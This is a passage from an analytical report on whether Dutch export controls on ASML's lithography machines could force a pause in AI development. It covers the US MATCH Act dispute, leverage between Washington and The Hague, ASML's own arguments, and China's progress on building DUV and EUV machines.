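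ASML has an obvious interest in denying the claim, but a diverted machine would be hard to hide from the company because the machines send back telemetry and depend on ASML's engineers. Even so, the claim came at an awkward time for Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch minister for foreign trade, who was about to visit Washington to argue that the existing controls worked.

### The dispute at the end of 2026

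During that visit, on 23 June, Sjoerdsma signed a declaration that brought the Netherlands into Pax Silica, an alliance on chips and AI that the United States had launched in December 2025. Its members, which include Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia, coordinate their supply chains to rely less on China. The Netherlands had attended the launch but waited to sign on the same day as the European Commission. Gore-Langton reports that the cabinet hoped to look like a reliable partner and so persuade Congress that a stricter law was unnecessary.

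Pax Silica makes PauseAI's request more awkward. The Netherlands has now promised to work with several of the countries whose fabs it would have to cut off, in an alliance meant to secure the supply of AI hardware. A Dutch minister could still propose safety conditions to the other members, who might listen more readily to a fellow member than to an outsider. But banning exports to South Korea or the United States would be hard to reconcile with the declaration.

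The Dutch government has since hardened its tone. In June Sjoerdsma said that export control works best "when countries cooperate out of conviction", according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In November the foreign ministry called measures that reach across borders "unacceptable between partners". On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the US bill went "far, far too far", as Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*. He said the bill could leave ASML unable to do business in China. The cabinet was preparing in case the bill passed, and was working with Brussels because it would affect the whole EU.

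Four days later the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, defended Europe's export controls as "effective" and said there was "no leakage" (Euronews, *EU tells Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe*, 2026). The same day, Peter Wennink, who ran ASML before Fouquet, complained that Europe should have done more to protect the company from American interference (Nieuws.nl, *Oud-topman Wennink verwijt Europa nalatigheid bij beschermen ASML*, 2026).

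The EU could respond with its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since the end of 2023. The instrument allows it to retaliate when another country uses economic pressure to force a change of policy, including by restricting exports. In 2024, Van der Lugt called for the EU to use it. She argued that when Washington overruled the Dutch decision on older machines, the dispute changed from an export control matter, which belongs to The Hague, into a trade matter, which belongs to the EU. If the MATCH Act passes, her argument becomes stronger, and the EU might be able to legally withhold ASML's machines from American buyers. But it could do so only in response to coercion, and would have to lift the restrictions once the coercion stopped, whatever AI developers were doing by then.

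The MATCH Act had cleared one congressional committee by June. In July, lawmakers moved to add three measures against China to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Reiners names the MATCH Act as one of three bills set to join the defence bill, but writes that it still looked unlikely to pass until a scandal in November over Nvidia chips smuggled to China through Singapore.

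On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the three bills needed to join the defence package (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The MATCH Act is not yet law, but the Netherlands may soon have 150 days to decide whether to comply.

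### Who has the leverage?

Casteels concludes that Washington has the leverage over ASML. The company earned less than one per cent of its 2025 revenue in Europe, and its machines depend on American parts. The Netherlands also has far fewer substitutes for American markets and components than the United States has for Dutch consent. He compares this to June 2026, when the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models outside the United States, and Europeans lost access for nearly three weeks.

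Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, think Europe has more power. By Casteels's account, they argue that Washington needs Dutch cooperation to keep advanced lithography out of China, so Europe can ask for something in return. Casteels finds the reasoning sound but says they confuse Europe with the Netherlands. Washington prefers to deal with one capital at a time, and The Hague decides whether to grant a licence.

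The Bruegel argument explains why American officials spent years persuading the Dutch even though they had legal tools of their own, and why even the MATCH Act first gives allies time to act voluntarily. But the Netherlands has less leverage when the United States can act without its consent, as it did with the older DUV machines in 2023. If the MATCH Act passes and the White House enforces its restrictions, Dutch refusal will delay them by at most 150 days.

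Casteels's evidence, though, mostly shows that the United States can stop ASML from selling machines. That matters less for a pause on AI, because PauseAI also wants to stop sales. Neither the de minimis rule nor the Foreign Direct Product Rule can force ASML to deliver a machine that Dutch law forbids it to export. Either government can therefore block a sale, so the Netherlands can refuse to supply Taiwan even though it can't supply China against American wishes.

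The United States would retaliate. It could withhold the light source made in San Diego, without which ASML can't build EUV machines. This threat would have little immediate force against a complete supply cut-off, since ASML would not be shipping EUV machines anyway. It would be much more dangerous to conditional supply, a more moderate scheme that needs some deliveries to continue, because Washington could block those deliveries and leave ASML with no customers.

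Such a step would also hurt American chip companies, because it would prolong the shortage that Washington wanted to end. The outcome would depend on which government could hold out longer. The Dutch government would have to keep its restrictions in place for a year or more before fewer machines meant fewer chips, while American pressure could begin at once and extend beyond the chip trade. The earlier use of Ukraine as a bargaining point suggests that year could be uncomfortable for the Dutch.

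European support would strengthen the Dutch position, but so far the Commission and the Dutch cabinet are united in defending ASML's right to sell. Van der Lugt recalls that in 2023 the largest member states were more worried about the effect of American subsidies on their car industries and saw ASML as something to trade for relief. A proposal to give up most of ASML's sales for AI safety would test their solidarity much more than the MATCH Act does.

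### Other uses for the same leverage

Those who do want to withhold machines disagree about the purpose. Johnny Ryan, an Irish digital rights campaigner, wants Europe to use ASML against the Trump administration. Boekestijn's plan, published in December 2026, would trade machines for access to American AI models. His main threat is to withhold machines from the United States. American rules can't prevent that, but for EUV machines it would need the EU's help. His fallback of selling EUV machines to China is weak because American rules can prevent those sales. Under either proposal, ASML would resume deliveries once the United States had given way, for example by dropping a tariff.

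Laurens Dassen, a Dutch MP for the pro-European party Volt, has proposed a use closer to PauseAI's. In his 2026 policy paper, *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*, he asks MPs to endorse a list of requests to the government. He wants an AI treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Netherlands would first form a coalition of middle-sized countries, which are not competing to build the most powerful AI, and the coalition would then try to bring in the United States and China.

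Dassen sees ASML as the reason other countries would take Dutch leadership seriously, particularly on verification. He proposes registers of who owns advanced chips and where they are, sensors in data centres, and security features in the chips themselves. Export rules could block access to chips or make it conditional on verification, but he doesn't ask the government to withhold lithography machines. His immediate request is for a research programme with ASML on how to check what AI chips are being used for.

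The proposal faces indifference at home. Dassen notes that the governing parties' coalition agreement mentions artificial intelligence twice and asylum 31 times. The proposal also rests on the slightly exaggerated claim that nobody can make an advanced AI chip without EUV, when Nvidia's A100 was made without it. But the Netherlands could start a research programme while the dispute over the MATCH Act continues, because this needs neither a new legal ground nor American permission, though ASML would have to take part.

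## What does ASML say, and are restrictions pushing China to build its own machines?

ASML's leaders have spent several years asking governments for fewer export restrictions. They mainly argue that a country that can't buy ASML's machines will learn to build its own. If they are right, using ASML's monopoly to pause AI would also help end that monopoly.

### What ASML's leaders have said

In January 2023, while the Dutch and US governments were negotiating over DUV immersion machines, ASML's then chief executive, Peter Wennink, said the company had no representatives in the talks because they were "geopolitical, not geobusiness" (Meyer, 2023, *Pivotal chipmaking player ASML is about to help the U.S. stymie Chinese production*). He also warned that a broad ban could disrupt the supply of chips for cars, computers and phones. He was blunter after he retired, telling Dutch radio in July 2024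 that the debate was driven by "ideology" rather than facts, and that officials in Washington had come to see him as a friend of China (Lim, 2024, *China is still a decade behind the U.S. in chip technology*).

His successor, Christophe Fouquet, doubts that the controls are still about security. In September 2024 he said the security case for them was "getting harder and harder" to make and that they had become more "economically motivated" (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML CEO calls out US export curbs as "economically motivated"*). Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, gave him some support in November 2026, pointing out that the United States still allows the sale of certain advanced AI chips to China while demanding stricter controls from its allies (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*).

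The former American officials Dylan interviewed give a different account. They say the US controls of October 2022 put American toolmakers at a disadvantage, Lam Research most of all, and that Washington accepted this partly to win Dutch support. If so, the policy is unlikely to have been designed to help American companies. But van der Lugt says the same rules spared American etching tools, which suggests that it was.

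Fouquet told Reuters in May 2026 that tighter curbs would push China to create competing tools. "If I put you in a desert", he said, and cut off your food, "how long does it take you to make your own garden?" (Global Times' *ASML CEO says tighter curbs to push China toward creating competing tools*, 2026). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese competitors (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). He hoped American politicians would see after the midterm elections that the act was a bad idea (Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod*, 2026).

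In November Fouquet said he accepts export controls on very advanced technology, but thinks they shouldn't leave a country so hopeless that it doubles or triples its own efforts. He argued that selling China older machines would keep it dependent on Western equipment and a fixed distance behind. *阿斯麦CEO耍心机* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, reports him saying that ASML has held close to 100 per cent of the Chinese market for nearly 30 years. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, has adopted the same argument, saying that restricting ASML too much would only speed up Chinese innovation. Having said this in public, his government would find it awkward to announce a much wider restriction of its own.

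Fouquet and Wennink both want Europe to respond more firmly to American pressure. In March 2025, Fouquet said Europe must "decide for itself what it wants" and hinted that companies without enough support might leave (van Gerven, 2025, *ASML boss calls for European pushback against US*). Van Gerven thinks leaving was never realistic, because so many of ASML's suppliers are in Europe. Wennink said in November 2026 that Europe didn't need to use ASML against anyone, but could have told Washington that the company was European and to keep its hands off (Nieuws.nl). Wennink's position would rule out both Boekestijn's plan to trade machines for access to American AI and PauseAI's plan.

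These statements all concern China, trade or European independence, and none discusses making machine sales depend on how safely customers develop AI. A joint opinion piece that ASML (2026) published in May comes closer. In it, Fouquet and six other chief executives, including Arthur Mensch of the French AI developer Mistral, asked Europe to simplify its digital rules and not to "regulate ahead of innovation". They wanted the rules to work as "agile guardrails" and did not propose any limit on the most capable models.

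### What ASML stands to lose

ASML has a financial interest in making these arguments. A third of its sales in 2025 were to customers in China, and it expects about 20 per cent in 2026. It also earned €3.3 billion from maintaining and upgrading machines around the world in the third quarter of 2026, more than a quarter of its sales. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) says the bill puts up to $9 billion in sales at risk.

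The net loss would probably be much smaller. One analyst cited by Reuters estimated it at a single-digit percentage of sales, and JPMorgan's Sandeep Deshpande expected other customers to buy considerably more, though not enough to make up for the lost sales to China. The AI boom has pushed ASML's sales to record levels, and demand exceeds what it can supply.

PauseAI's demands would remove that cushion, because they also cover the customers who would otherwise buy the machines meant for China. ASML also has a stake in AI development through its €1.3 billion investment in Mistral in 2025. A moratorium on superintelligence might limit what Mistral could build, and would certainly limit the growth in demand that ASML is expanding its factories to meet.

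ASML's conduct in 2023 suggests how it might respond to a restriction announced in advance. In January, the Netherlands agreed to limit exports of DUV immersion machines, but it issued licences that let ASML keep shipping them until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent 37 DUV machines to China in October and November alone, and China's share of its annual sales doubled to 29 per cent. According to Dylan, the surge surprised the Dutch government, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte reportedly reprimanded Wennink in person. The government then revoked some of the licences early. A government planning a cut-off would have to impose it without such a delay, or customers would use the time to stock up on machines and parts.

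### Protest and retaliation

China's commerce ministry has objected to the MATCH Act since April 2026, when it promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies. China has been friendlier to the Dutch government, whose resistance to Washington it has good reason to encourage. During a visit by foreign minister Tom Berendsen in November, the two governments issued a declaration supporting continued talks on semiconductors and export controls.

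China has also shown that it can hurt the Netherlands. In the autumn of 2025, the Dutch government intervened at Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, and a Dutch business court suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive. Within a day, China began countermeasures, including a ban on exports from Nexperia's factory in Guangdong, according to IO+'s *Netherlands and Nexperia* (2025). The article defends the intervention in principle but notes that it disrupted the European supply it was meant to secure. The company was still split in April 2026, when *Bits&Chips* reported that its Chinese branch was switching to fully local production.

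In October 2025, China tightened its export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that electronics makers need. The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, suggested that Europe could respond by restricting exports of DUV machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *European think tank suggests punitive DUV machine export ban*. Such an exchange would favor China in the short run, because factories that run out of parts would have to stop before fabs that can't buy new lithography machines.

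China already can't buy EUV machines, so it would have little reason to retaliate if the Netherlands refused to sell them to Taiwan or the United States. The Amsterdam demands would give it a reason, because they also cover the DUV machines that Chinese fabs still buy. China would have much less to complain about if it had first signed a treaty that set the same conditions for everyone.

### What China can build

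PauseAI's page describes a China that makes advanced chips with imported DUV machines and low yields, which is still broadly true. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026), and the most advanced chips it makes in quantity are still of the 7-nanometre generation. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that SMIC is expanding its plants for these chips, but quotes a supply chain executive who calls local lithography tools "a blank spot". The chips are getting better. In May 2026 Alibaba's chip unit presented an AI processor with three times the performance of its predecessor. Observers compare the new processor to Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip designed for export to China.

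The main change in 2026 is that China has started making its own DUV immersion machines. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* broke the news in July, and ASML's share price fell. "Mass production" overstates the scale, since Aishengna, a Shanghai company, had delivered five machines for chips of the 28-nanometre generation, and fabs were still testing them (DIGITIMES, *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation*, 2026). ASML makes about 130 comparable machines a year (James, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, 2026).

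A machine that can make 28-nanometre chips can't necessarily make 7-nanometre ones, because that takes repeated exposures that line up to within a few nanometres or less. Dutch export rules use this accuracy to separate the most sensitive DUV machines from the rest, with thresholds at 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres. Chinese toolmakers still have to reach that accuracy and maintain it across thousands of wafers a day.

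China is much further from a working EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government project involving Huawei had built a prototype from parts of older ASML machines and components bought second-hand through intermediaries. The prototype produces EUV light but hasn't made a chip. About 100 recent graduates were reverse-engineering parts for the project, and sources in it said the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees.

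In a May 2026 interview republished by AIChief, Fouquet said the evidence points to "very little, if any, progress at all". He said that nobody can reverse-engineer a machine they don't have, and that ASML never trained its Chinese staff on EUV. Neither point rules out the Reuters account, because engineers could have learned about EUV at ASML in the Netherlands and then moved to China. Low and colleagues note that ASML struggles to enforce its contracts there, and privacy laws limit how closely it can track former employees.

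A start-up called Langdao Silex presented a separate Chinese EUV light source in October 2026. The company says that 90 per cent of the components are Chinese, but the source produces only 15 watts (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*), while ASML's machines use several hundred. At lower power, each wafer takes longer to expose, so each machine would make far fewer chips. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. He says an earlier Chinese DUV machine also caused excitement, but he has not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

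| | Achieved by late 2026 | Chinese target | Outside forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion machine | Five delivered, in testing | 20 machines in 2027 | 7-nanometre chips at commercial scale in the mid-2030s |
| EUV light source | 15-watt prototype | Commercial product in 2029–2031 | None found for the source alone |
| Complete EUV machine | Prototype that produces light but no chips | Working chips in 2028, or more likely 2030 | Commercial scale in 2037–2039 |

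The targets and forecasts in the table refer to different milestones. China could make a few working chips in 2030 and still not reach large-scale production until 2037, because most of the work comes between those two stages. ASML shipped its first experimental EUV machines in 2006, and TSMC began commercial production with EUV in 2019. Low and colleagues estimate that ASML took 12 to 14 years to get from prototype to commercial scale, and they add this to 2025, the date of the Chinese prototype.

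A weakness of their method is that it relies on one example, ASML. China may move faster because it can skip the dead ends that ASML explored, such as using xenon instead of tin to make the light, and because it has stolen trade secrets and hired people who know the technology. A state fund with $48 billion to invest also lists lithography among its targets. But ASML could rely on suppliers such as Zeiss that were already the best in the world, while Chinese companies have barely begun to develop photoresists for EUV. Low and colleagues are also unsure how much AI will help. If AI speeds up engineering as much as it has sped up software, their estimate of the late 2030s could be too late, although engineers would still have to build the mirrors and test the machines on real wafers.

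The experts Jo interviewed also doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese industry representative, expects Chinese lithography to become more competitive between 2028 and 2030. That seems plausible for the less demanding DUV machines but not for EUV.

### Do the controls speed this up?

China wanted its own lithography machines long before the Netherlands restricted exports. SMEE, the oldest Chinese lithography company, was founded in 2002 to make DUV machines, 17 years before ASML's EUV licence expired. It built a prototype machine for making 90-nanometre chips in 2011 but has sold almost none since. A Chinese chip executive told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that no chipmaker had "ever dared" to use a home-grown machine in its fab.

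The controls seem to have changed the behaviour of Chinese fabs more than the ambitions of the Chinese state. While a fab could buy from ASML, using a Chinese machine instead would have produced fewer working chips and lost money. Once SMIC could no longer buy ASML's better machines, it had a reason to help a Chinese supplier, and by September 2025 it was testing a 28-nanometre machine from Yuliangsheng, a company with links to Huawei. Testing in a working fab is very valuable to toolmakers because they find and fix most faults by running real wafers there. Chinese makers of etching and cleaning tools have already gained many customers in this way.

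Research on earlier export restrictions also supports ASML's prediction. In Engelsberg Ideas' *ASML and the West's technology dilemma*, the economics writer Duncan Weldon describes a recent paper on American restrictions against China in the 2000s and 2010s. Chinese imports of the restricted goods fell at first. Later, the affected firms spent more on research and held more patents, an effect the paper calls "economically meaningful in magnitude and persistence". But a firm can file many patents without producing a machine that a fab wants to buy, and probably few of the goods restricted in those decades were as hard to copy as an EUV machine.

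Weldon's historical examples support the case for the controls. Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. The water frame, a spinning machine first used in England in 1769, still reached France by 1779 and the Netherlands by 1785. Economic historians generally think the bans raised the cost of copying British methods and delayed their spread. Western controls during the Cold War seem to have held back Soviet industry for longer.

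The controls on China have also delayed its progress in chipmaking. TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips in 2018 and now makes 2-nanometre chips, while China still can't mass-produce chips beyond 7 nanometres. With EUV machines, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would almost certainly be more advanced than it is now.

Fouquet's warning is more convincing for DUV than for EUV. China has been unable to buy an EUV machine since 2019, so it already has a strong reason to build one, and another American law would add little to that incentive. It can still buy some DUV immersion machines from ASML. Ending these sales, along with maintenance for the machines already in China, would give every Chinese fab a reason to work with local suppliers.

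### If the restrictions reached Taiwan, South Korea and the United States

The Amsterdam demands would extend the problem to ASML's best customers, TSMC, Samsung and Intel. These companies have so far had no reason to support a competitor, and they even invested in ASML to help it finish EUV. If the Dutch government refused them machines, they would have a reason to support a rival, and they already have the money and far more experience with EUV than SMIC.

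An American rival would also start with advantages that China lacks. ASML has its light source business in San Diego, develops some of its measuring equipment in San Jose, and has a large research centre in Connecticut. It makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, which paid for some of the early research. The United States doesn't have the mirrors, which the German company Zeiss makes only for ASML, so a great deal would depend on Germany. If Germany supported the Dutch, an American company would have to develop its own optics, but if Germany preferred to keep selling, the company might be able to obtain most of an EUV machine's essential parts.

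Substrate, a San Francisco start-up founded by a protégé of the investor Peter Thiel, says it can compete with ASML. It has raised more than $100 million and reached a valuation of over $1 billion. It wants to print chips with X-rays, which have a shorter wavelength than EUV light. Fouquet isn't worried, because he sees "still a huge difference" between wanting such a machine and having one. He says ASML had its first EUV image 30 years ago and needed 20 more years to turn it into a manufacturing system, although 80 per cent of the machine already existed in earlier products. Low and colleagues are also sceptical of Substrate. Another American company, xLight, is developing a more powerful light source that uses a particle accelerator, but it wants to supply ASML rather than compete with it.

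A Dutch restriction could improve Substrate's prospects even if its technology got no better. At present, Substrate has to convince chipmakers that it can beat ASML. If the Netherlands cut off supply, Substrate would only need a machine that worked well enough, and the US government would have a security reason to pay for it. Conditional supply would create less pressure to develop an alternative, because chipmakers could accept the conditions. TSMC might well prefer admitting inspectors to spending ten years developing another machine.

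Nikon in Japan already competes with ASML in DUV immersion machines, although ASML has almost 99 per cent of the market. A chipmaker that disliked the Dutch conditions could order from Nikon, and Nikon would have a reason to expand. PauseAI's demands would therefore work for these machines only with Japanese support.

None of these rivals could replace ASML's EUV machines quickly enough to prevent the chip shortage that a cut-off would cause from 2028, so a Dutch government that wanted to force negotiations within two or three years could largely ignore them. But China might also be selling EUV machines by the late 2030s. If it were, countries enforcing a pause that lasted that long would need China to agree to control its own exports, in addition to controlling ASML's.
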